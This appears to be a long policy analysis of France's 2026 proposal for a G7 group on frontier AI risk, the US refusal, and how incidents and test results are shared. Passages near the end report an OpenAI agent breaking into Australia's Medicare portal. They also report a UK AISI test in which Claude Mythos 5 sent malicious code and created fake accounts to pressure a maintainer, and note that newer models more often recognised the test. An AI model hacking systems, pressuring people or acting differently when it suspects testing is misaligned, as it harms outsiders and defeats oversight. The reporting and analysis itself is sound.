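The Force may have no legal duty to be more open. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires groups that advise the government to announce their meetings, let the public attend and make their papers available, with exceptions for secrets. It exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials, and everyone publicly named as a member of the Force is a federal official. The president's science council has outside members and normally falls under the act. Its report on risk, which the Force commissioned almost as a side task, may therefore be easier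 for the public to obtain than the Force's own report.

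## May to December 2026: the French plan for a G7 group and the American refusal

France was already organising G7 talks on the risks of AI when Trump created the Force. In May the G7 digital ministers, including the United States representative, had promised to discuss how to make their frameworks for assessing AI risks easier to compare. The talks would include the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that studies economic policy, and members of the international network of government bodies that test advanced AI.

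Governments need comparable frameworks before they can make much use of each other's test results. Suppose a British tester and a Japanese one both rate a model's hacking ability as moderate. The British tester may mean that the model can exploit a published flaw, while the Japanese tester may mean that it can break into a defended network. A minister reading both ratings would learn little and might wrongly conclude that the two countries agree.

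The ministers accepted that AI systems could have design flaws or security weaknesses, and that criminals or hostile states could misuse them. They did not mention models that escape human control. Even this cautious text followed months of negotiation, CP24 reported.

After the promise of talks, Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI, tried to get the G7 countries to commit to a high-level working group. She told the Senate that she had held two ministerial meetings for this purpose, in September and October, according to Κουνέλη.

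The September meeting was probably the one that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, described on the 22nd, though Karadeglija's report of his remarks does not mention France. Solomon had his own idea, a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before their release. He had also raised AI safety with other G20 countries the previous Friday. The week before, Prime Minister Mark Carney had said that a body like the Financial Stability Board would make sense. The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis, to bring together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. It watches for risks and coordinates standards from a small office in Basel, but it can't force a country to adopt them.

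A Canadian board of this kind would have been a permanent organisation with a role before each launch, which goes further than anything France is known to have put in writing. Solomon spoke about it on the same day that Trump, at the United Nations, rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

### What France wrote after the October meeting

Le Hénanff hosted the second meeting by video on 20 October. All seven countries attended, along with the European Union and the OECD, according to 春夏冬. France then issued its chair's summary, which went further than the May declaration. The summary listed as a risk unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. It also called for a coordinated approach to understanding and sharing information about risks and incidents, whereas in May the ministers had promised only to discuss how to compare their frameworks.

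France wrote that the ministers had discussed measures developers could take, and that the talks had revealed converging approaches within the members' own jurisdictions. But it attributed to the French presidency alone the claim that the opportunities and risks of frontier models are inherently global. The reasoning is that companies develop and release these models across borders, and that their effects cross borders too. France may have limited the attribution because at least one other member, most likely the United States given its position, would not accept the claim.

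The high-level group appeared as one of several options for strengthening coordination. The G7 divides its work into tracks, each run by a different set of ministries, and in a footnote France listed four existing channels that deal with the security of AI:

- the digital and technology working group;
- the cybersecurity working group, made up of national cybersecurity agencies;
- the cyber expert group, made up of specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities;
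- the Ise-Shima cyber group, which belongs to the foreign ministers' track.

The new group would have made it easier for these tracks to work together, including in a fast-moving emergency that affected several of them. If a new model could break into the software banks use to send payments, for example, cybersecurity agencies would want to patch the software, central banks would want to know whether to suspend payments, and foreign ministries would want to know whether another government was using the model. Each might receive different information through its own channel, and a group of senior officials could put that information together the same day.

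Le Hénanff gave the Senate a more ambitious description two weeks later. The table compares the two versions, as 春夏冬 and Κουνέλη relayed them.

| | Chair's summary, 20 October | Le Hénanff, 4 November |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Ease coordination between G7 tracks | Assess the safety of the most advanced models |
| Information on risks and incidents | Members need a coordinated approach, but the group's own part is unclear | The group would exchange it |
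| Status | One option among several | A commitment she had sought from the members |

The two versions may describe the same plan. France may have proposed a group to assess models, then softened the text when it could not get agreement. Or Le Hénanff may have been summarising a complicated proposal for senators. It matters which version the Americans turned down, because a group that coordinates other committees is much easier to call unnecessary than one that examines dangerous models.

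### What France left open

No known account of the plan says who would have sat on the group. "High-level" normally means senior officials rather than engineers. 春夏冬 pointed out that Japan would have to coordinate its representation across several ministries, because the four existing channels do not all belong to the same ministry. The other members would presumably have had the same problem.

Access to models is a bigger gap, because a G7 group without the United States would have had much less to assess. France wanted to use the work of national bodies, in voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts, so a company could have refused to take part. Most companies with frontier models are American, and in June the US government had shown that it could stop every foreigner from using a model. It might have been able to keep French and German testers from examining Anthropic's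 next model even if Anthropic had agreed.

France also does not seem to have settled whether the group would have its own staff or budget. It wanted the group to draw on existing institutions, and named the OECD's working party on AI governance, several organisations that write technical standards, and the G7's reporting scheme for developers, as well as the network of testing bodies, which the United States helped to launch in 2024. The group would probably have collected others' findings and decided how to respond.

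It is also unclear who would have seen the results. If the group published its assessments, it could warn hospitals and banks, but it might also show criminals which model to try. If it kept them secret, governments could be franker with one another, but the public would have to trust their conclusions. The same choice arises with incidents. If a French official learned from an American colleague that a model had attacked a power company, the official would need to know whether France could warn its own power companies.

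Japan's minister, Fujii Hisayuki, told the October meeting that it was very important for the G7 to deepen its discussion of frontier models, and offered to cooperate with the other members and the OECD on risk assessment and information sharing. 春夏冬 noted that Japan gains when the G7 builds on existing work, because it can bring in the Hiroshima AI Process. A new institution would start a contest over who designs and leads it. Canada wanted a board that evaluated models, Japan wanted to build on its own process, and France had proposed something in between. The United States was the main obstacle, but the other six might also have struggled to agree on the details.

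At the same meeting, France also proposed an international platform for scientific cooperation on the risks young people face online. The United States evidently did not object, and according to the Japanese government, discussions on launching the platform will follow. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the ministers only for that part of the agenda.

### The testimony of 4 November

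Le Hénanff told the senators that the United States would not issue a joint statement for now and wanted the other six G7 countries to wait for the American assessment. According to Κουνέλη's Greek version of Politico's report, she regretted this and said that France would continue with the subject "as Europeans".

The G7 seems to have been a small part of the hearing, since Public Sénat's summary does not mention it. The summary focuses on her defence of a sustainable, inclusive and sovereign French "third way" in AI and her refusal to depend on Chinese or American models. She also argued that public bodies should use their purchasing power to support French technology companies. Senators asked her about the environmental footprint of data centres, unequal access to technology across the country, and cyberattacks.

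Her remark about a joint statement implies that the other six were ready to sign one, though none of them is known to have confirmed this. It also shows that the Americans refused a joint statement as well as the group. Such a statement could have described the risks and promised to share information without mentioning the group. If Washington would not sign any joint text on the subject, France could not have rescued the plan just by improving the group's mandate.

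### Which assessment the others were asked to await

Le Hénanff did not identify the American assessment in the published account. The most likely candidate is the Force's 120-day report, due in February 2027. The Force adopted its charter five days before the G7 ministers met, which would have given an American official at that meeting a new reason to ask for patience. The Force also has to work out what the federal government should be responsible for, and the administration has some reason not to make international commitments on this before it has decided.

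But this is an inference that no known source makes. The Force commissioned a separate report on risk from the president's science council, and that report is closer to what France wanted to discuss. The Americans might also have meant tests of particular models, or a review of how the June framework was working. The word itself is little help, because Le Hénanff spoke in French and her remark was translated at least once.

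She suggested resuming the talks in December, even though the Force's deadline was not until February. Perhaps nobody had told her how long the American work would take, or she hoped for an interim answer. France also had a practical reason to propose December, because its G7 presidency ends with the year.

If the Americans did mean the Force's report, waiting for it would put France at a considerable disadvantage, because the G7 presidency will have passed to the United States by February. Nobody has promised to publish the report either, so the allies might never see it.

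### The White House's answer

The unnamed White House official who pointed to the Force warned of needless bureaucracy and objected that France had proposed a body without clearly defined powers.

This differs somewhat from the position Le Hénanff reported. A request to wait for an American assessment leaves room for an agreement in the spring, while calling the group needless bureaucracy is an objection to the idea itself, which a few months of study would not remove. The two positions are compatible if different officials were speaking, if the request to wait was a polite refusal, or if Washington disliked this particular group but had not ruled out some other arrangement. There is no public evidence of an American counter-proposal.

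The official was talking to a reporter, so the exact wording shouldn't be given much weight. But the complaint about unclear powers is fair, because the chair's summary describes a group with a purpose but no membership, procedures or authority.

### The American line since 2025

The refusal was consistent with a position the administration had held for most of Trump's second term. In February 2025 France hosted an international AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance warned against paralysing the technology with regulation. The United States declined to sign the summit's statement, which dozens of other countries supported. Britain also declined, but because it said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

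The United States took the argument to the G20 this autumn. On 1 September, before a two-day ministerial meeting in North Carolina, a White House official said Washington would urge members not to create new institutions for governing AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. Stan described the argument as procedural because Washington was asking other countries not to set up rule-making bodies, rather than offering rules it preferred.

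Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, hosted the meeting. Unusually for a meeting of governments, the guests included Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, who attended in person, and Elon Musk, who joined by video. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety.

The ministers ended with a joint statement that included, as one of three principles for emerging technologies, a call for countries not to introduce regulations that would hinder innovation by companies, according to Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026). The statement also mentioned deploying technologies "in a secure and reliable manner". The principle on regulations does not rule out new institutions, so the statement does not show that Washington got everything it wanted. But France belongs to the G20,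 and its representative presumably accepted the text.

France therefore had seven weeks' public notice of the American position before the October videoconference. Le Hénanff may have hoped that a group with no power to make rules would not count as an institution for governing AI. That hope was reasonable, because the administration does take part in some international work on AI. It leads the Pax Silica initiative on supply chains and agreed in September to set up a channel with China for AI incidents. Its objection seems to be to standing bodies in which other countries could gradually gain a say over American companies.

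### The arguments for refusing and for joining

The best argument for the refusal is that the G7 already had four channels for AI security, listed in France's own footnote, and France was proposing another to coordinate them. Every such group needs meetings, papers and people with security clearances, and the few officials who understand frontier models are already busy. The G7 Research Group records that the leaders at Evian had also agreed to rely on the cyber expert group to improve information sharing, "in light of the recent developments regarding frontier artificial intelligence models". An American official could say that the G7 had chosen its method in June, with Trump's agreement, and that France was trying to replace it before anyone had seen whether it worked.

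France could reply that someone needs to connect the four channels because they are separate. Three of them deal specifically with cybersecurity, so none of the three is a natural place to discuss a model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen, or one that deceived its operators without hacking anything. The obvious American response is to widen the remit of the fourth, the digital working group, which would be quicker than creating a new body. France is not known to have published an explanation of why this would not be enough.

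The Americans have a more serious argument about secrecy. Detailed results from a hacking test can show attackers what a model can help them do, and each additional government that receives the results makes a leak more likely. The United States already shares much of its most sensitive intelligence with Britain and Canada through the Five Eyes alliance, so it can warn these close allies without a G7 group. France, Germany, Italy and Japan do not belong to the alliance. Washington might also hesitate to share information about unreleased American models with France, which, Le Hénanff told the Senate, wants to buy fewer American models and support their competitors.

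But the United States could give the other members a useful warning without sharing its tests. It could say that a model due in three weeks can exploit a certain kind of payment software, and withhold the benchmark and the score. A country can also be attacked with an American model even if it doesn't buy American models. France can consistently want both independence and warnings, since both desires come from the same worry.

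Another argument for the refusal is that committing to joint assessments in October would have decided part of what the Force is studying before it could give its advice. This is a good reason to wait before creating a permanent body, but a weaker reason to refuse to share incident reports. Sharing them would not commit the United States to any particular rule at home, and incidents in which AI agents break into other people's networks will happen before February.

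France's strongest argument is what happened in June, when Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users and the allies lost two models overnight, with no say in the decision. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised that frontier models could be dangerous, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press story on WOKV. A group that examined models together might have given the other governments some warning of the danger and a chance to argue for a narrower restriction.

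The G7 group would probably have made little difference to the directive itself. The directive rested on American export-control law, which a G7 committee could not have overridden, and Washington was unlikely to delay an urgent decision to consult six other governments. The group might have mattered more during the next two and a half weeks, when the allies were still without the models and depended on talks between one company and one American department.

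The heads of the AI companies gave some support to each side. At Evian, Altman said that countries needed an "international forum" to draw up guardrails for AI, and that safety should not be left to technology companies. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis argued for an American-led coalition at a closed lunch with Trump and the other leaders, and that Canada supported the idea. The lunch produced nothing binding. The administration might have accepted an American-led coalition more readily than a group designed in Paris, though the request to the G20 in September suggests that Washington did not want a new body of its own either.

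The official's complaint about vagueness is the most persuasive part of the American position, because France had left nearly every practical question open. But governments normally settle such questions by negotiating, and the United States asked the others to wait and is not known to have offered a narrower mandate.

### What France and others did next

France had other ways to continue, some already under way. The day after the hearing, French and Japanese officials met in Tokyo for the first session of their technology policy dialogue in almost two years. 日本時事新聞's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催 AIセキュリティや量子技術を議論* (2026) lists four subjects: AI security, mobile networks, quantum technology and the protection of young people online. The two governments must have arranged the meeting before Le Hénanff testified, so it was not a response to the American refusal.

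Her promise to carry on "as Europeans" has some legal backing. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. France, Germany and Italy can therefore get some of this information through European law, without American consent, but Britain, Canada and Japan can't.

Some G7 work on AI risk continued with the United States taking part. Finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok on 15 October, and Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the next day that the G7 planned tabletop exercises on the risks of AI to the financial system. In these exercises, officials talk through an imaginary crisis to find out who would do what. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reported that no date had been announced. The French group might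 have encouraged similar preparation in other fields.

On 9 November, five days after the hearing, France obtained a broader but looser agreement. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing of models "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. Both promises are close to what Le Hénanff had wanted from the G7, and this time some of the companies that own the models had agreed to them directly.

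The Paris Call's promises are weak, however. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the phrase "where appropriate" lets a company decide that outside testing is not appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Google and Meta had promised external audits in the White House accord six weeks earlier. Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the accord. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both, which suggests that at least two leading developers saw no conflict between the American approach and a more international one.

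The two companies may still find it hard to keep the Paris promise. In September, Saillofest reported that Washington had refused to let them submit their latest models to independent evaluation. If the government refuses again, a company could tell France, with some justification, that outside testing was not appropriate.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing the risks of AI, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He had made a similar appeal in Geneva in July at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where he warned against letting the technology "vibe-code" humanity's future, a reference to programmers who let AI write software they barely check. The Geneva meeting brought together all 193 member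 states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

Every American objection to the French group applies more strongly to this proposal. It would involve far more governments, including rivals of the United States, and independent oversight is much closer to the international control that Trump denounced in September. A supporter of the G7 plan could therefore argue that Washington had rejected the mildest version it was likely to be offered. Seven allies would have shared information voluntarily, and an American government that feared a worldwide regime might have had good reason to help this modest alternative succeed.

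Le Hénanff's December talks were still only a proposal at the start of the month. No known report gives a date for them or an American reply. G20 leaders are also due to meet in December, in Miami, with the United States as host. Stan expected the other members to spend the autumn negotiating against the position Washington had set out in North Carolina. The G20 cannot compel anyone, as Stan pointed out, but governments cite its language when they act at home. If the leaders endorse a sentence against new AI bodies, American officials will be able to quote it back to France when the United States takes over the G7's agenda in January.

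## Whether the Force does what the G7 group was meant to do

The White House official who dismissed the French group pointed to the Super Intelligence Force as the American approach. Comparing only those two would be unfair to the US government, because the Force is one part of its work on frontier models. The June framework, which deals with early access to the models, and the White House accord, which deals with the companies' own controls, therefore have separate columns below.

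"Documented" means that a public text or known event settles the entry, even by showing that the function is missing. "Promised" means that somebody has committed to the function or proposed it, but nobody has publicly shown it working. The G7 group never existed, so no entry in its column can rank above "promised".

| Function | The Force | June framework | White House accord | G7 group (proposal only) |
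|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Unknown: no sign that it runs tests | Documented: voluntary government reviews | Promised: companies monitor their own models | Unknown: probably left to national bodies |
| Judging risks | Promised: a report due in February 2027 | Documented: officials have treated at least one model as "covered" | Promised: each company judges its own models | Promised: governments assess the most advanced models |
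| Sharing incident reports | Promised: companies warn the US government early | Unknown: nothing in the order, and the framework is secret | Documented: no duty to tell anyone outside the company | Promised: governments tell one another |
| Setting standards | Promised: national standards for reporting incidents | Promised: a secret benchmark for hacking skill | Promised: each company's own minimum | Promised: methods that countries can compare |
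| Foreign governments' access to results | Unknown: nothing announced | Unknown: allies may not qualify as trusted partners | Documented: none required | Unknown: France left this open |
| Publication | Unknown: no promise to publish its report | Documented: the government has withheld the rules | Promised: a roadmap from each company | Unknown: France left this open |
| Enforcement | Promised: no tolerance for late reports, but no stated penalty | Documented: none in the order, though export controls took two models offline | Documented: none | Promised: voluntary cooperation only |

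The United States has gone well beyond France's proposal on testing. American officials have examined models before their release, while the G7 group would probably have had no laboratory. But the June benchmark measures only hacking skill. The Force has commissioned a study of some of the other dangers France raised, though a general study of pathogens won't establish whether a particular new model can help someone make a pathogen.

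The Force comes closest to the French plan on incident reporting. Under the Force's system, however, companies would report to Washington, whereas France wanted governments to report to one another. Even if the American system worked as intended, allies might never learn of an incident.

The entries on standards cover different things: a secret exam for hackers, a company's internal minimum and a definition of a reportable incident. None of them would help a Japanese official compare a British test with an American one. France wanted to use existing bodies for this. The October chair's summary, as relayed by 春夏冬, singled out the international standards organisations ISO and IEC and two European ones, ETSI and CEN-CENELEC. Including the European bodies may have made the idea less attractive in Washington.

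No American column contains a commitment to show results to foreign governments. A domestic task force can replace an international group for many purposes, but it can't keep foreign governments informed unless it chooses to share what it learns. The French plan hadn't settled this either, but according to Κουνέλη, it made exchanging information a purpose of the group, so French officials would at least have had a place to ask.

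### If the Medicare portal had been French

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

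Australia is not in the G7. Suppose the agent had entered a French health insurance portal instead, and each of the four arrangements was already running.

Under the June framework, American officials might have known that the model was good at hacking if OpenAI had submitted it for review, but they would not have learned from the review that it had broken into a portal in France. The framework's clearinghouse for software flaws could have helped if somebody had reported the flaw that the agent used, but the order does not require public disclosure of such flaws. *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, from the German technology news site heise, concluded that the NSA and its partners would decide who fixes a flaw and when. French officials might have received a patch without learning that an agent had already used the flaw.

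Under the accord, OpenAI's internal team should have noticed the intrusion and told the board committee. An external auditor might later have asked why the controls failed, and the answer would have gone to the same committee. The accord does not require any of them to notify Paris.

The Force's planned early-warning system would have alerted the US government, perhaps within days. An American official would then have had to decide whether to tell France. Allies often warn each other about cyberattacks, so the US might well have warned France, but the Force has announced no commitment to do so. It may also have a reason to hesitate, since companies will report more freely if they expect Washington to keep their reports confidential.

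The French group was meant partly to make that call routine. If OpenAI had told Washington within a week, the American member could have told the French member the next day. But if OpenAI had told nobody, the group would have known no more than the Australian government did, and France would have waited until September too.

All four arrangements depend on the developer noticing what its agent has done and telling a government, and none guarantees that the developer will do so. The accord comes closest to ensuring that the developer notices, because it promises monitoring. The Force has demanded prompt reports but has not published a deadline or a penalty. The G7 group could only have passed on what one of its members already knew.

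How much faster reporting would have helped therefore depends on when OpenAI noticed the breach. If it knew in June, a duty to report quickly would have saved most of the three months. If it found the breach in September while searching old logs, a faster channel between governments would have saved almost no time, and only better monitoring would have helped.

France has one protection that Australia lacks, because the EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Under a code of practice that OpenAI signed in 2025, a developer should send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI might have argued that a breach with minor effects was not serious, and the Office could not fine a developer under these rules until August 2026. Still, this is a legal duty, while the other four arrangements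 all rely on goodwill. European data protection law would have helped less. It gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the regulator after discovering a breach of personal data, but the operator of the French portal would not have known there was anything to report.

Finance has a better channel than health. At Evian the G7 leaders, including Trump, gave finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts the job of assessing how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, techpartner.news reported. Their statement also called for information sharing between financial regulators, banks and technology companies, according to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026). If the agent had broken into a French bank, French and American officials would already have had a group in which to discuss it. Washington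 had therefore accepted for banks much of what France later proposed for everything else. AI incidents can also link countries outside banking, because the same agent can break into a hospital in one country and a power company in another. This weakens the argument an American official could make that finance is a special case because trouble at one bank can spread abroad in hours.

The Paris Call of 9 November, which OpenAI signed, might help next time. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists incident reporting among the areas that need "tangible and immediate results". It also repeats, almost word for word, the October summary's claim that the risks of frontier models are inherently global, but this time all the signatories endorsed it. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the signatories also promised mechanisms for shutting models down,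 and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text lacked effective enforcement. In the Medicare case, a shutdown mechanism would have helped only after somebody had noticed the agent.

### What foreign testers already find

American models already undergo tests by foreign governments. The best-known tester is UK AISI, the British institute, which usually works with the developers' consent.

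Its October 2026 report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, concerns a July hacking test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had done this.

In some replays, the testers told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. When they asked the model separately whether such an attack would be harmful, it often said yes, so ignorance of the harm doesn't seem to explain the behaviour.

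This finding differs in kind from a score for hacking skill. Two models could score equally well on the NSA's benchmark even if only one of them attacked strangers, and a government that knew only their scores would treat them alike.

The British evidence has limits too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off, so the test doesn't show how often an ordinary customer would see such behaviour. Anthropic nevertheless called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but more often said they were being tested, so they may have become safer or just better at recognising a test.

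The episode also complicates the case for having more governments test models, because the institute's own test sent malicious code to someone outside the institute. If seven governments each ran such tests with internet access, a real accident would be more likely. A joint group could help by agreeing on how to contain the tests.

Testers in other countries still depend heavily on the developers and on Washington. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that on 1 June the European Commission confirmed its own agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos. Eleven days later, the American directive barred all foreigners from Mythos 5, with no exception for the Commission. The interruption was short for UK AISI, which had the model for its July test. But in September Washington reportedly refused to let Anthropic and OpenAI submit their latest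 models to independent evaluation. It is unclear whether this refusal covered UK AISI, but it may affect the institute's next report.

EU law gives the AI Office a more secure position. Since August, it has been able in certain cases to demand access to a model on the European market and evaluate it. This power is more useful after a model's launch than before it.

### The network of testing institutes

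Government testers also have an international network. The United States hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The network was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and had an American chair. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy are the only G7 countries that are not individual members, though the EU represents them.

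In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", which the Trump administration had already removed from the name of its own testing centre. The United States did not disown the network, and the American representative approved the G7 digital ministers' May declaration, which uses the new name.

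It is harder to judge how much the Americans still contribute. If the Commerce Department's centre no longer publishes its evaluations, it has less to show its colleagues, though it can still attend meetings and discuss methods.

In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers ran similar tests on Meta's Llama 3.1, partly to find out how small differences in method changed the results. Testers need to know this before anyone can compare their scores. Anyone could download Llama, so the testers needed no special access, but they would have needed the developer's help to run the same tests on Mythos.

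In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested two closed models, a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, before their release and published reports on both. Although both countries are G7 members, they did this through a partnership between their two governments, with the consent of both companies, and didn't need a G7 working group.

The network is not set up to warn its members about incidents, however. Australia, a founding member, still learned of the Medicare breach three months late. Its testers had colleagues in the United States, but none of them was responsible for warning Australia about an incident at an American company, and they may not have known about it.

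### What a G7 group could have added

A G7 group would have added little to the testing, which France seems to have planned to leave to existing bodies. The group would have been useful for what happened after a test.

Suppose the British institute had sent its early findings on Mythos to such a group in August. A French cybersecurity official could have warned the maintainers of software that French hospitals use, and a Japanese central banker could have asked whether banks were running the same model with its safeguards off. Technical staff at a testing institute can also contact maintainers and banks, but they may not know whom to write to, and a bank may not act on their email. A group of senior officials from several ministries would have had more authority.

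春夏冬's account of the October summary supports this reading, since it mentions a "unique role" for the G7 in coordination among like-minded countries. The group would have served more to help governments reach each other in an emergency than to test models, and the need for that doesn't depend on how well the United States tests its own models.

The group might also have produced very little. The British institute can already warn the French government directly, and senior officials who meet twice a year are not much use in an emergency. Without a rule on how quickly members must share what they know, the American member could have waited three months to share a finding without breaking any promise. France does not seem to have proposed such a rule.

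After the American refusal, the Paris Call took up part of the G7 group's work. Its first commitment is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and methods that keep up with the models. According to the Élysée's text, no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. A common method agreed without the American government could still become influential if Anthropic and OpenAI use it, because other governments would then receive results in a form they can compare. But the American government will have its own results, which it does not have to put in that form.

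### Whether a national body is faster

Supporters of the American approach can argue that models change too quickly for seven governments to agree on how to respond, while a national body needs only its own government's approval. The events of June support this, since Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users three days after Fable 5's release. By contrast, France held two ministerial meetings in the autumn that produced no joint statement.

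Developers also face commercial pressure to keep government reviews short. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm, notes that some in the industry wanted to cut the government's early access from 90 days to 14. The final period was 30 days. If six more governments had to examine each model in turn, even a week each would add six weeks to every launch, and developers would have a strong incentive to stop volunteering their models.

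But the Commerce Department made the fast decision in June, and the Force has no power to make such decisions. The Force has been much slower in its own work, and by early December it still had not published a definition of an incident.

Disagreement can slow national decisions as well as international ones. *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes months of reported debate inside the administration between those who feared what advanced models could do in a cyberattack and those who feared holding back the industry. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and the government finished its framework three and a half months later, at the end of July. A G7 group would probably have taken longer, but that is still a long time in this field, and Anthropic had released a successor to Mythos by then.

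The speed argument also applies only to functions that need consensus, such as issuing a joint statement or setting a common standard. Once the members had agreed on what they could share, they could have exchanged incident reports as fast as they liked. An American official wouldn't have needed Italy's approval to tell a French colleague that an agent had entered a French portal. Consensus would have slowed down creating the group much more than its daily work.

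Even a quick decision isn't very useful to a country that hears about it late. No international body was involved in the Medicare case, so the three-month delay wasn't caused by a need for consensus. The directive on Fable shows the risk of acting quickly on evidence that few people can check. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak that prompted the directive exposed only minor flaws, a second opinion from the British testers might have spared hundreds of millions of users an interruption.

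### Whether allies can rely on assessments they cannot see

France and others can answer that they can't build their own safety policy on secret American results. If the US government told Germany that a new model was safe enough to release, German officials wouldn't know which dangers the testers looked for, whether the safeguards were on or what score would have counted as a failure. They also wouldn't know whether the testers meant safe for Germany, since an American test might reasonably start with American power stations and software.

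Because the June framework is still secret, German officials know roughly as much about the American threshold as the American public does.

Allies had already begun to worry about their position after the June directive. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a think tank in Brussels, told Chan that cutting off advanced models could leave Europe, Canada and others "in an extremely vulnerable position". Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". Li (2026) observed in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* that AI companies were asking for global rules at Evian while American strategic interests increasingly shaped those rules.

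These complaints are mostly about losing access to models, not about being unable to see test results. But both problems matter when Washington asks allies to depend on American technology. On 25 June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, rejected a global framework for governing AI and told a summit in Washington that countries should not try to build the whole technology supply chain at home, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He offered partnerships and "innovation sovereignty" instead. Fable was still offline that day because of the government's order. An ally that took his advice would need some confidence in how Washington decides which models are dangerous, and the administration had given allies very little basis for that confidence.

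Still, governments often rely on assessments they can't fully check. They act on warnings from foreign intelligence services without learning the source. Aviation regulators accept much of one another's work when they approve a new aircraft, rather than repeating every test. They can do this because they know one another's methods and have their own experts. They can also act independently, as China and the European Union did when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States did, after the aircraft's second crash in March 2019.

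This suggests that allies don't need the full results. A short description of what the testers examined, and a warning when a model crosses a threshold, would help a competent foreign agency decide what to check itself. Washington could provide both without revealing its benchmark. It might also benefit from doing so, since the British work on Mythos found behaviour that a test of hacking skill alone would miss.

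Shared evidence is also a weaker argument for the French plan than it first seems. France had not settled whether members would see test results, and the United States could have joined the group and kept the important ones secret. Britain gets its evidence by running its own tests, and the EU has legal powers that a G7 group would have lacked. Japan and Canada would have gained more, because they have neither Britain's record of testing American models nor the EU's legal powers.

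No known case shows an ally making a bad decision because it trusted a secret American assessment. The Medicare breach is not an example, because Australia had no assessment to trust. Its government only needed someone to tell it in June that an agent had got in.
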